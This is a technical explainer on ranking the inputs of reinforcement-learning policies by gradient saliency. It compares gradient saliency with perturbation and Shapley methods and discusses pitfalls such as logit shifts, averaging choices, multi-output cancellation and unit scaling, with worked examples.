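# Ranking the inputs of a reinforcement-learning policy by gradient saliency, and how far such rankings can be trusted

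## What it means to rank a policy's inputs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score. Training produces a policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that maps a description of the current situation to an action. Such policies play video games, steer walking robots and control industrial plants, but nobody can tell from their weights which inputs an action depends on. One common way to find out is to take the gradient of the action with respect to each input, average its absolute value over many situations, and sort the inputs by the result. This saliency ranking takes little compute, but an input can matter to a policy in several senses, and the gradient directly measures only how much a small change in the input changes the action.

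### States, actions and policies

The program that acts is the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. At each time step the environment is in some state, which reaches the agent as a row of numbers: a pressure, a speed, a distance. Each of these numbers is a state feature. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that scores the step. The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment onward, usually with later rewards discounted:

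$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1.$$

Training searches for a policy with a high expected return. The states that the trained policy reaches when it runs in its environment are called its visited states, and they are the natural set over which to average a gradient.

Many training methods also estimate how good a situation is. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. The state value $V(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ if the policy chooses every action, including the first. In Q-learning, the network estimates Q-values and the agent takes the action with the highest one. Other methods train the policy network directly.

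Policies also differ in their outputs. Some return the action itself as a continuous number, such as a motor torque or a valve opening, which the analyst can differentiate directly. Others choose from a set of actions (left, right, fire) and return a probability for each. The network gives each action a raw score, called a logit, and a final step converts the logits to probabilities. The action "left" has no derivative, so the analyst has to pick a logit, the logarithm of a probability, or a Q-value to represent it. "Action output" here means whichever quantity the analyst differentiates.

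### Slope as a measure of importance

Take a controller for a room heater. It has two inputs, the indoor temperature $T$ and the outdoor temperature $O$ in degrees Celsius, and it sets the heater's power in kilowatts by the rule

$$P = 0.5\,(21 - T) + 0.1\,(15 - O).$$

The partial derivative of $P$ with respect to $T$ is the rate at which the power changes as $T$ changes and $O$ stays fixed. Here it is −0.5, so one degree of warming indoors reduces the power by half a kilowatt. The derivative with respect to $O$ is −0.1, so indoor temperature ranks first by a factor of five in absolute value. Both derivatives are constant in this controller, but in a neural network they change from state to state, so ranking the inputs requires averaging over states.

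The method came out of image recognition. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a classifier's score for a class such as "dog". They began with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of pixels, so the size of each weight measures its pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the score at that image. If a pixel's derivative is large, a small change to that pixel changes the score a lot. A single backward pass, the same operation used in training, computes all the derivatives. Baehrens and colleagues, in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), had already used the local gradient of a class probability as an "explanation vector"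 for a single classified point.

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the technique to game-playing agents, where it became known as Jacobian saliency, after the matrix of partial derivatives. Their network had two branches, one for the state value and one for the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the state value and measures how much the choice of action matters. They took the absolute gradient of each branch with respect to the frames of the driving game Enduro, and the two branches gave different maps of what was important at the same moment. The value branch had large gradients along the road, especially at the horizon where new cars appear, and also on the displayed score. The advantage branch had large gradients only when a car was immediately ahead.

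Later researchers applied gradients to short lists of named features. *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gave a simulated four-legged robot 64 inputs in nine groups, including joint positions, joint torques and foot contacts, and ranked the groups by importance for balance recovery, trotting and bounding. It used integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Four groups (joint positions, the direction of gravity, and the linear and angular velocity of the body) accounted for about 80% of the total importance. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) used the plain gradient on a policy that runs industrial air compressors, with inputs such as tank pressure and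 forecast demand. Rankings of named inputs are easier to interpret than heat maps over video frames, where the viewer has to guess which object the bright pixels belong to, and they can be used directly to decide which sensors to fit or watch.

### Two other ways to score a feature

Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, class gradient methods as feature-level explanations, alongside methods that alter the input and watch the output. The second family goes by the name of perturbation saliency. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, turned to it because they found Jacobian maps hard to interpret. They blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and recorded

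$$S_i(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f(s) - f(s'_i)\rVert^2,$$

where $f$ is the vector of logits and $s'_i$ is the state with patch $i$ blurred. As they point out, the difference inside the bars approximates a gradient in one chosen direction, the direction of the blur, whereas an unrestricted gradient may point towards images that no game would ever show. The price is time, since each patch needs its own run of the network. Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, compared the families on a small grid world in which a red agent must fetch a green object. The perturbation maps highlighted the agent and the target. The gradient maps were faster to make, but they also had noticeable saliency on features irrelevant to the task.

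Shapley attribution comes from the theory of cooperative games, where the problem is to split a joint payoff fairly among players. Let $v(C)$ be the payoff that a subset $C$ of the $n$ players can secure. Player $i$'s share is its average marginal contribution over all subsets of the others:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\bigr].$$

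Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate the Shapley value with a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties hold 49 each and a third holds 2. Any two parties can pass a law but none can alone, so each gets a share of one third. To explain a model, the features become the players and the model's output becomes the payoff. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave this version its usual name, SHAP. The shares add up to the difference between the actual output and a base value, which is the output expected when no features are known.

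The methods can disagree even on a controller as simple as the heater. Suppose that indoor temperature averages 20 degrees and outdoor temperature 10, so that the heater typically draws 1 kW. On a cold evening the readings are 19 and 5, and it draws 2 kW. For a linear rule with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee's formula for the Shapley value reduces to the slope times the feature's distance from its average. The two inputs therefore tie, with indoor temperature contributing 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 kW and outdoor temperature 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 kW. Perturbation saliency also gives a tie if the analyst replaces each reading with its average, but if the analyst instead changes each reading by one degree, the changes in power have the same five-to-one ratio as the slopes. Both results are correct, because the slope measures the response to one degree, while the Shapley value also reflects how many degrees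 the feature has moved from its average.

Given a payoff function, Shapley values are the uniquely fair way to divide credit among the inputs. But a network has no defined output when some of its inputs are missing, so someone has to decide what replaces them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the uniqueness theorem leaves this consequential choice open. Beechey and colleagues illustrate the problem with a vehicle that turns right at a junction where a road sign gives a direction and a distance. One imagined agent tosses a coin when it cannot see the direction, while another can manage with either item. Both turn right with certainty when they see the whole sign, yet the direction gets a share of 0.5 and the distance 0 for the first agent, while each gets 0.25 for the second.

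### Interventions and counterfactual states

Changing an input to see what happens is an intervention, which means setting a variable to a chosen value regardless of what would normally determine it. This differs from selecting cases where the variable happened to have that value. On evenings when the room is cold, it is usually cold outside as well, so records of those evenings mix the effects of both readings on the heater. Holding an ice pack against the indoor sensor changes that reading without changing the weather. In *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022) base their importance measure on this distinction. It measures how an action would have differed if one feature had been different.

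Such a question needs a counterfactual state, a copy of a real state with new values for chosen features. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019) uses the term more narrowly, for a minimal change that makes the agent choose a different action, such as altering a Space Invaders screen just enough that the agent shoots instead of moving right. The broader sense is more useful for testing a ranking, because a change that leaves the action the same is also informative. Some altered copies are not possible states. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) observes that blurring or masking pixels produces images the game could not generate, and that a network's response to them may not be well defined. Atrey and colleagues instead altered the underlying game and used it to render the new screen.

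### Three questions behind one list

People read a saliency ranking as an answer to at least three questions: what the network is sensitive to, what changes its decisions, and what its performance depends on. Beechey and colleagues draw a related distinction between an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. They criticise earlier applications of Shapley values for often leaving unclear which of these they explained, and the same criticism applies to gradient saliency.

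At a single state, a gradient measures exactly how sensitive the action output is to a feature, meaning how fast the output changes in response to a small change in that feature. For a policy with a continuous action, any change in the output also changes what the agent does, even if only slightly.

When a policy chooses from a discrete set of actions, the gradient is less closely tied to the choice, because a logit can change considerably without changing which action ranks first. Wang, Meng and their co-authors note that a small change to a feature may therefore leave the chosen action unchanged and produce an importance of zero, the same as for a feature with no influence at all. Measuring the change in the Q-value avoids this problem but can assign high importance to a feature that has no effect on the action. In their example of a policy that waters a crop, pests lower the expected harvest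 whatever the agent does, so a pest count would have a large effect on every Q-value and none on the amount of water. In the game Seaquest, Wang, Schaul and colleagues found that the best and second-best actions differed in Q-value by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15. With a gap this small relative to the state value, the slope of a Q-value may reflect mainly how promising the situation is, and only slightly which action to prefer.

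Gradient saliency is even further from measuring how much an input contributes to a policy's performance. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) describe an agent at a junction where the left and right routes to its destination are equally short. The agent turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise, so the sign determines the turn but doesn't affect the length of the journey. A high saliency score for the sign would therefore not show that it helps the agent perform well.

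Analysing the network's estimate of the return does not help either. In a small grid world from the same paper, the best move is north from every square, so knowing its position cannot help the agent. Yet Shapley values applied to the Q-values gave the vertical coordinate a share of −0.5 in the starting row, because the predicted return is 8 from that row and 8.5 on average over the grid. The coordinate received a share because it helps predict the return, even though it does not help the agent obtain it. In noughts and crosses, inputs that do matter to the player scored zero. A perfect player always draws against a perfect opponent, so the predicted return is zero in every position and every square scores zero, including the two holding opponent's marks that the player must block at once or lose.

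Measuring how much a policy's performance depends on a feature requires removing the feature and running the policy without it. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this by defining the payoff function as the expected return when the policy has access to only some of the features. Yu and colleagues instead trained new walking policies on only the four top-ranked groups of inputs. These did about as well as policies with all nine groups, while leaving out key groups sharply reduced performance or the rate at which training succeeded. This is good evidence that the ranking identified a sufficient set of sensors for the task, but weaker evidence about the policy originally ranked, because a new policy can learn to manage without an input that the original policy relies on.

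## How the ranking is computed

For a policy $\pi$ with one continuous action, the procedure has six steps:

1. Collect $N$ states, $s_1, \dots, s_N$.
2. Run the policy on each state $s_i$ to get its action, $\pi(s_i)$.
3. Backpropagate from the action to the input. This gives the partial derivative of the action with respect to every state feature.
4. Take the absolute value of each derivative.
5. Average these absolute values over the states, separately for each feature $j$, to get its score $G_j$.
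6. Sort the features by $G_j$, largest first.

In symbols, the score is

$$G_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial \pi(s_i)}{\partial s_j}\right| .$$

Bezold and colleagues use this formula for their air compressors. Engineers had already used similar averages to find which inputs of a large simulation matter, and *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) surveys that work.

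Backpropagation computes all the derivatives at a state with at most four to six times the computation of one policy run, according to Kucherenko and Iooss, however many features there are. For 800 states, that is equivalent to at most about 4,800 runs. Nudging each feature in turn and rerunning the policy would take $N(d+1)$ runs for $N$ states and $d$ features, or 52,000 runs for the same 800 states and 64 inputs, the number Yu and colleagues gave their robot. Backpropagation requires a differentiable policy, however. A decision tree has no useful gradient because its output is flat between sudden jumps.

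The absolute value of each gradient has to be taken before averaging. Suppose a robot in a corridor steers away from the nearer wall, and one of its inputs is the distance to that wall. As this distance grows, the robot steers less to the right if the wall is on its left, and less to the left if the wall is on its right. The gradients in these two cases have opposite signs, so their plain average over a run is close to zero, although the robot relies on the distance all the time. Kucherenko and Iooss credit Campolongo and colleagues with introducing absolute values to prevent this cancellation.

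The signed average is still worth keeping alongside $G_j$. *NeuralSens* (2020), a software package for this kind of analysis, reports the mean, standard deviation and mean square of each slope. If the signed mean is as large as $G_j$, the slope never changes sign. If the standard deviation is also zero, the action changes linearly with that feature.

### Choosing the states and the average

A gradient ranking depends on the states at which the gradients are computed, as well as on the policy. Suppose a policy computes $a = 0.5x + y^2$. Its slopes are 0.5 for $x$ and $2y$ for $y$. In operation the policy keeps $y$ between −0.1 and 0.1, and if $y$ is spread evenly over that range, its average absolute slope is 0.1. $x$ therefore ranks first over the visited states, with a slope five times as large. If the analyst draws $y$ uniformly at random between −1 and 1, its average absolute slope rises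 to 1 and $y$ ranks first.

Researchers have used both random states and states that the trained policy visited. Bezold and colleagues generated 800 random states. For their perturbation maps, Xing and colleagues used visited states: 1,000 in the grid world, 10,000 in the game Breakout and 2,500 in a driving simulator. Visited states show which inputs drive a policy in service. Random states also cover emergencies that a competent policy rarely meets, but they include combinations of readings that the real system may never produce. Computing the ranking on both takes little computation, and if the order differs, the slopes must vary a good deal between regions of the state space.

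Successive states visited in a run are nearly identical, so 800 consecutive states carry much less information than 800 from separate runs. Even a sample of independent points can be too small. In a test on a function with four inputs, Kucherenko and Iooss used averaged squared slopes to put an upper bound on each input's importance. With fewer than 30 points, the estimated bound could fall below the true value. A simple check is to resample whole runs, recompute the ranking each time, and see which neighbouring features change places.

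Averaging the absolute slopes is also only one option. Many analysts square the slopes, average them and take the root. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, treat both as members of one family,

$$M_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial \pi(s_i)}{\partial s_j}\right|^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

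Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the mean absolute slope, and $\alpha = 2$ gives the root mean square. As $\alpha$ increases, the score approaches the largest absolute slope in the sample. Higher values of $\alpha$ therefore favour features that matter a lot in a few states. For example, one feature might have a slope of 1 in every state, and another a slope of 4 in a tenth of the states and 0 in the rest. Their mean absolute slopes are 1 and 0.4, but their root mean squares are 1 and 1.26, so the order reverses.

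Pizarroso and colleagues show how far this can go with the function

$$Y = X_1^2 + 2X_2 + \tfrac{1}{10}\sqrt[3]{X_3},$$

whose inputs they drew from a standard normal distribution. By mean absolute slope $X_2$ beats $X_1$, with 2 against about 1.6, while by root mean square the two tie at 2. $X_3$ comes far behind on both counts. Once $\alpha$ exceeds about 4, however, its score climbs steeply, because a cube root is extremely steep near zero. They take this as a warning against discarding $X_3$. That is sensible if the policy has some critical region where an otherwise idle input takes over, but in this function the steep stretch is tiny: moving $X_3$ from −0.001 to 0.001 changes $Y$ by only 0.02. A high score at large $\alpha$ is a reason to look at the states that produced it.

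Normalizing the scores at each state can also change the weighting unintentionally. Xing and colleagues divide the scores at each state by the largest score at that state, so that every map runs from 0 to 1. This is harmless when an analyst looks at a single map, but if the analyst averages the maps, a state in which the policy hardly responds to any input counts as much as one in which it responds sharply.

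### Policies with several outputs

Most robots and industrial plants need more than one action at a time, and a gradient ranking needs one number to differentiate. Consider a two-wheeled robot that sets its wheel speeds from a target speed $v$ and a heading error $h$:

$$u_{\text{left}} = 0.5v + 0.8h, \qquad u_{\text{right}} = 0.5v - 0.8h .$$

If the analyst adds the two outputs and then differentiates, $v$ scores 1 and $h$ scores 0, because the heading terms cancel. If the analyst differentiates each output, takes absolute values and then adds, $v$ scores 1 and $h$ scores 1.6. The first calculation ranks inputs by their effect on the robot's total wheel speed, so it doesn't count steering, which depends only on $h$.

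Summing a policy's outputs before differentiating is an easy mistake to make, since automatic differentiation starts from a single number and the sum is the quickest way to get one. Sometimes the analyst does want the sum. For instance, the Shapley values of Bezold and colleagues explain the policy's summed output over all compressors, so a feature that only shifts work from one compressor to another would get little credit.

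Adding the gradients after taking their absolute values avoids the cancellation, but it assumes that the outputs are in comparable units. The gradients of a steering angle in degrees will outweigh those of a throttle setting between 0 and 1. Dividing each output by its permitted range helps, and ranking the inputs separately for each output avoids the problem. Separate rankings become unwieldy for the large models that now control some robots. *STAR* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model turns camera images and a written instruction into a sequence of future actions, of which the robot executes the first few before the model plans again. The analyst then has to reduce the sequence to a number, for example by averaging the actions and measuring how far the average points in one chosen direction. The resulting ranking applies only to that direction.

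Bounded actions raise another question. Many policies compute an unbounded number $u$ and squash it into the permitted range with a function such as the hyperbolic tangent, $a = \tanh u$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial s_j} = (1 - a^2)\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial s_j}.$$

In any single state, squashing multiplies every feature's slope by the same factor, so it doesn't change their order. It can change the order of the averages over many states, because the factor is 1 in the middle of the range and nearly 0 at the ends. Suppose the slopes of $u$ with respect to two features are 1 and 0.5 in a state where $u = 0$, and 0.2 and 2 in a state where $u = 2$. The average slopes before squashing are 0.6 and 1.25, so the second feature ranks higher. After squashing they are about 0.51 and 0.32, so the first feature ranks higher.

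The squashed output is what the motor or valve receives, so its gradient is usually the better choice. This gradient gives almost no weight to states where the action is close to its limit. If the simulator clips the action after it leaves the network, backpropagation through the network alone will miss the clipping, so the analyst should also check where the limit is applied. For policies that sample actions around a mean, the analyst must likewise choose which output to differentiate. Bezold and colleagues use the deterministic output, which leaves out any effect a feature has on the amount of randomness.

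Many training methods produce two networks, one for the policy and one that estimates the return, and the analyst can differentiate either. Differentiating the return network ranks the inputs by how strongly they affect the predicted return. Because the two networks often share their first layers and are saved in the same file, it helps to state which one a published ranking came from.

### Inputs from the past

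A recurrent policy carries memory between steps in a row of numbers called the hidden state. It updates the hidden state with each new observation and uses it to choose the action. Bezold and colleagues' compressor policy includes an LSTM, a common recurrent layer. The ordinary gradient with respect to the current observation treats the hidden state from the previous step as fixed, so it leaves out whatever a feature contributed at earlier steps.

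A small example shows how much it can miss. Let the memory be a running average of a feature $x$, and let the action depend on that average and on the present value of $y$:

$$h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + 0.1\,x_t, \qquad a_t = h_t + 0.3\,y_t .$$

The slope of the action is 0.1 for the current $x$ and 0.3 for the current $y$, so $y$ ranks first. But the action also depends on earlier values of $x$, with a slope of 0.09 for the previous step, 0.081 for the one before that, and so on. The slopes for $x$, including the current one, add up to 1, so a lasting shift in $x$ eventually moves the action more than three times as far as an equal shift in $y$. To capture this, the analyst has to backpropagate through the earlier steps. Randomly generated states have no history, so the analyst has to supply a hidden state when using them with a recurrent policy, but can avoid this problem by replaying recorded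 runs.

Other policies receive the past directly, as a stack of recent observations. The game-playing agents of Wang, Schaul and colleagues, for example, get several video frames at once. Each feature then appears as several inputs, and the analyst has to combine their scores. Suppose a policy computes a speed from two successive positions, $a = 5(x_t - x_{t-1})$. The slopes are 5 and −5. Adding their absolute values gives position a score of 10. Adding the slopes before taking the absolute value gives 0, which correctly reflects that moving both positions by the same amount leaves the speed unchanged. The score of 10 is the right one for deciding whether the policy needs the position sensor. But sums of absolute values tend to grow with the number of copies, so a feature that appears four times has an advantage over one that appears once.

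### Logits, probabilities and log-probabilities

A policy that picks from a list of actions usually converts its logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a(s)}}{\sum_b e^{z_b(s)}} .$$

The gradient of the logit has a serious flaw, although the logit seems the obvious quantity to differentiate because it is the last thing the network computes before the softmax.

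Add the same function of the state, $g(s)$, to every logit. The new probabilities are

$$\frac{e^{z_a + g}}{\sum_b e^{z_b + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{z_a}}{e^{g}\sum_b e^{z_b}} = \pi(a\mid s),$$

because the factor $e^{g}$ cancels. The policy behaves exactly as before in every state. The gradient of each logit, on the other hand, has changed:

$$\frac{\partial (z_a + g)}{\partial s_j} = \frac{\partial z_a}{\partial s_j} + \frac{\partial g}{\partial s_j}.$$

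Since $g$ can be any differentiable function, the logit of a given action can have any gradient. For example, choosing $g = -z_a$ makes the logit of action $a$ zero in every state, so no feature has any saliency for it, but the policy does not change. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, made this observation about image classifiers, which use the same softmax, and concluded that individual logit gradients are "meaningless on their own".

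Lerma and Lucas (2023) demonstrated this in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* with VGG19, a standard image classifier. They added the same quantity to all its logits, which left the output probabilities unchanged. The quantity depended only on the network's activity in the top left corner of the picture. They then applied Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to draw a heat map over the image. The maps computed from logits now highlighted the top left corner, whether the picture showed a football or a dog, while the maps computed from probabilities were unaffected. Further training would not remove the added quantity, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities and so has zero gradient with respect to that quantity.

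Log-probabilities are immune. Taking the logarithm of the softmax and differentiating gives

$$\log \pi(a\mid s) = z_a - \log\sum_b e^{z_b}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log\pi(a\mid s)}{\partial s_j} = \frac{\partial z_a}{\partial s_j} - \sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,\frac{\partial z_b}{\partial s_j}.$$

The right-hand side is the slope of one logit minus the probability-weighted average slope of all the logits. Adding $g$ to every logit adds $\partial g/\partial s_j$ to the first term and, because the probabilities sum to 1, the same amount to the second, so the difference does not change. The gradient of the probability itself is $\pi(a\mid s)$ times this expression, so it does not change either. *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (2026), which deals with policies that decide what to measure next, contains the same result, that common logit shifts contribute nothing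 to the policy's sensitivity to its input.

Probabilities are immune to the shift, but their gradients tend to vanish when the network is nearly certain (Lerma and Lucas, 2023, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*). An example with two actions shows both problems. Let the logits be $z_{\text{left}} = x + 3y$ and $z_{\text{right}} = -x + 3y$. The feature $y$ raises both logits equally, so it has no influence on the choice. At $x = 0$ the policy is undecided, and at $x = 2$ it goes left with a probability of 98%.

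| Quantity differentiated | Slope for $x$ at $x=0$ | Slope for $x$ at $x=2$ | Slope for $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of left | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Probability of left | 0.5 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Log-probability of left | 1 | 0.036 | 0 |
| Log-probability of right | −1 | −1.96 | 0 |
| Logit of left minus logit of right | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Differentiating the logit ranks the irrelevant feature first by a factor of three. Using the log-probability of the favoured action corrects this, but its gradient shrinks almost as much as the probability's when the policy is confident. An average over visited states then mainly reflects those where the policy is uncertain. The analyst may want this, since a small change in those states could alter the action. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it is unaffected by the shift, and its gradient does not shrink as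 the policy becomes confident. With more than two actions, however, the analyst has to choose which two to compare, and the runner-up changes from state to state.

The gradients of an action's probability and of its log-probability always rank the features identically at a single state, because one gradient is a multiple of the other. The rankings can differ only after averaging over states, because the probability gradient gives less weight to states in which the action was unlikely. This fits preliminary tests by Lerma and Lucas. They could barely tell the two kinds of map apart with Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at one image, but the choice made a difference with a variant that accumulates gradients over a series of images.

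The algebra behind the logit problem is clear, but how much the problem matters in practice is less clear. Srinivas and Fleuret were puzzled that logit gradients in ordinary networks look so sensible when nothing in the softmax requires it. They suggest that a classifier's logits also contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like. When they trained classifiers to make this model fit real images better, the gradient maps became more structured and explanatory, and when they made the fit worse, the maps deteriorated. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that results from gradient methods varied significantly depending on whether they used logits or probabilities, and that logits were better for locating the relevant part of the image.

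These results concern photographs, where a good map picks out the object, so they only weakly support using logits with a policy. If Srinivas and Fleuret are right, the gradient of the logit for "left" may point to features that are typical of states in which the policy goes left but don't influence that decision. Log-probabilities or logit differences are safer for ranking what affects the choice.

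Q-values have a related problem. Every Q-value at a state includes the same state value, which corresponds to $g(s)$. It cancels when actions are compared, but its gradient can dominate the gradient of each Q-value. Unlike $g(s)$, it is not arbitrary, because training ties Q-values to the expected return. Subtracting the average Q-value over all actions before differentiating removes the state value.

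An analyst who wants one ranking for all the actions together has to combine their gradients, and cancellation becomes a danger again. The probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients always sum to 0. Xing and colleagues weight each gradient by the action's probability before adding, and take the absolute value last:

$$\left|\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\partial \pi(a\mid s)}{\partial s_j}\right| = \frac{1}{2}\left|\frac{\partial}{\partial s_j}\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)^2\right| .$$

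The sum of squares on the right measures how concentrated the policy is on a few actions, so the score measures how much a feature changes that concentration. When two actions are equally likely and no others are possible, the score is zero for every feature, even one where a small change would make one action more likely than the other. Summing the absolute values of the gradients instead, $\sum_a |\partial \pi(a\mid s)/\partial s_j|$, avoids this. This sum equals the average absolute log-probability gradient over actions drawn from the policy, so it is also unaffected by adding the same amount to every logit.

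### The same concern in perturbation methods

Methods that alter an input and measure the change in output must also separate how good the situation is from which action is best in it. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which the program Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the plan, but deleting it lowers the value of every move, so a method that records the drop in the chosen move's Q-value wrongly marks the queen as important. Deleting a certain black pawn leaves the chosen move as good as before but makes another bishop move better, so a method that compares all the action probabilities wrongly marks the pawn as important.

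Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), has one component for each error. For the queen, it converts the Q-values into proportions with a softmax and measures how far the chosen action $\hat a$ falls when the feature is removed, turning state $s$ into $s'$:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a).$$

A change that affects all the Q-values equally cancels, exactly as $g(s)$ did, so $\Delta p$ is zero. Puri and colleagues call this property specificity. For the pawn, they leave out the chosen action, apply a softmax to the remaining ones, and compare the results before and after with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They convert it into a similarity $K$, which is 1 when the other actions keep their relative standing and approaches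 0 as they are reshuffled, and combine the two parts with a harmonic mean:

$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}.$$

The harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low. They call this second property relevance.

Suppose three moves have Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and the agent plays the first. If removing a piece lowers all three values by 1, the piece scores 0. If it lowers only the chosen move's value, from 2 to 1, then $\Delta p$ is 0.24, $K$ is 1 and the piece scores 0.39. If it raises only the second move's value, from 1 to 2, then $\Delta p$ is 0.20, $K$ is 0.94 and the piece scores 0.33. Most of the difference between the last two scores comes from $\Delta p$, because the penalty for disturbing the other moves is mild in this example.

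Puri and colleagues tested the maps on forty club-level chess players, who each tried to solve fifteen puzzles. Players solved 57% of the puzzles without a map and 72% with SARFA maps, which also cut their average time from 78 seconds to 67. Two other kinds of map lowered the success rate, evidently by highlighting the wrong pieces. It fell to 41% with maps made by the method of Greydanus and colleagues, and to 25% with maps based on the drop in the chosen move's Q-value. In a separate comparison on 100 puzzles, SARFA also agreed better than the other two methods with the pieces that three strong players had marked as important. But a map can score well on these tests by pointing a person to the solution, even if it has low faithfulness, the degree to which a map matches what the program computes.

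Two of SARFA's choices are debatable. The relevance term is based on the assumption that a feature that affects only the alternative actions doesn't belong in the explanation. That works for explaining why a move is good, but the black pawn is part of the explanation for why the program chose that move over the other bishop move. The softmax over Q-values also makes the scores depend on the scale of the rewards. In a game such as Seaquest, where the two best actions have nearly the same Q-value, the softmax gives them almost equal probabilities, and $\Delta p$ will usually be tiny. Multiplying every reward by 100 would change the scores substantially without changing the best policy.

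### Units and scaling

A slope is a ratio of units, and the ranking depends on which units the inputs come in. Take a controller that sets its action from a pressure $p$ in bar and a flow $q$:

$$a = 0.5\,p + 0.002\,q .$$

The slope is 0.5 for pressure and 0.002 for flow, so pressure ranks first by a factor of 250. If pressure is measured in millibar instead of bar, its slope falls to 0.0005, because one bar is 1,000 millibar. Flow then ranks first by a factor of four, even though the controller is unchanged. In general, multiplying a feature by a constant $c$ divides its slope by $c$, so a suitable choice of units can put any feature with a non-zero slope at the top.

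The usual remedy is to multiply each slope by the feature's typical variation. If pressure has a standard deviation of 0.1 bar and flow has one of 50 units, the score for pressure is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and the score for flow is 0.002 × 50 = 0.1, twice as large. In millibar, the standard deviation of pressure is 100 and its score is still 0.0005 × 100 = 0.05. The score therefore doesn't depend on the units, and it measures how far the action moves when the feature moves by one standard deviation.

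There is theory behind this choice. Kucherenko and Iooss relate slopes to the total Sobol' index, the share of the output's variance that involves a given input, alone or in combination with others. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, with variance $\sigma_j^2$, the index satisfies

$$S_j^{\text{tot}} \le \frac{\sigma_j^2}{V}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial a}{\partial s_j}\right)^{2}\right],$$

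where $V$ is the variance of the action. The right-hand side contains the slope multiplied by the standard deviation, squared. For a linear controller the two sides are equal. Here the contributions are 0.05² = 0.0025 and 0.1² = 0.01, so flow accounts for 80% of the variance in the action. For other controllers the formula gives only an upper limit. A low score shows that a feature explains little of the variation, but a high score does not show that it explains much, and Kucherenko and Iooss warn that for highly non-linear models the two rankings can be very different.

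Many policies have this scaling built in. During training, the software subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation before the network receives it. The slope with respect to this normalised input is the slope with respect to the raw reading times the standard deviation, so the same network can yield two rankings. Subtracting the mean does not change the slope. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two image classifiers that computed the same function, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The plain gradient gave identical maps for both, while several methods that multiply the gradient by the input did not. Pizarroso and colleagues recommend normalising the inputs before training, and rescaling the slopes afterwards if the inputs were not normalised.

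Normalisation removes the effect of units, but the ranking still depends on what counts as a typical change. Some software divides each input by the sensor's full range instead of its standard deviation. If the pressure gauge reads from 0 to 10 bar and the flow meter from 0 to 1,000 units, the scores become 0.5 × 10 = 5 and 0.002 × 1,000 = 2, and pressure ranks first again. That ranking compares changes across each sensor's full range, which may never occur in the plant. On-off inputs fit neither scheme well. An alarm that sounds in one state in a thousand has a standard deviation of about 0.03, which reduces its score to almost zero even if the policy reacts drastically to the alarm.

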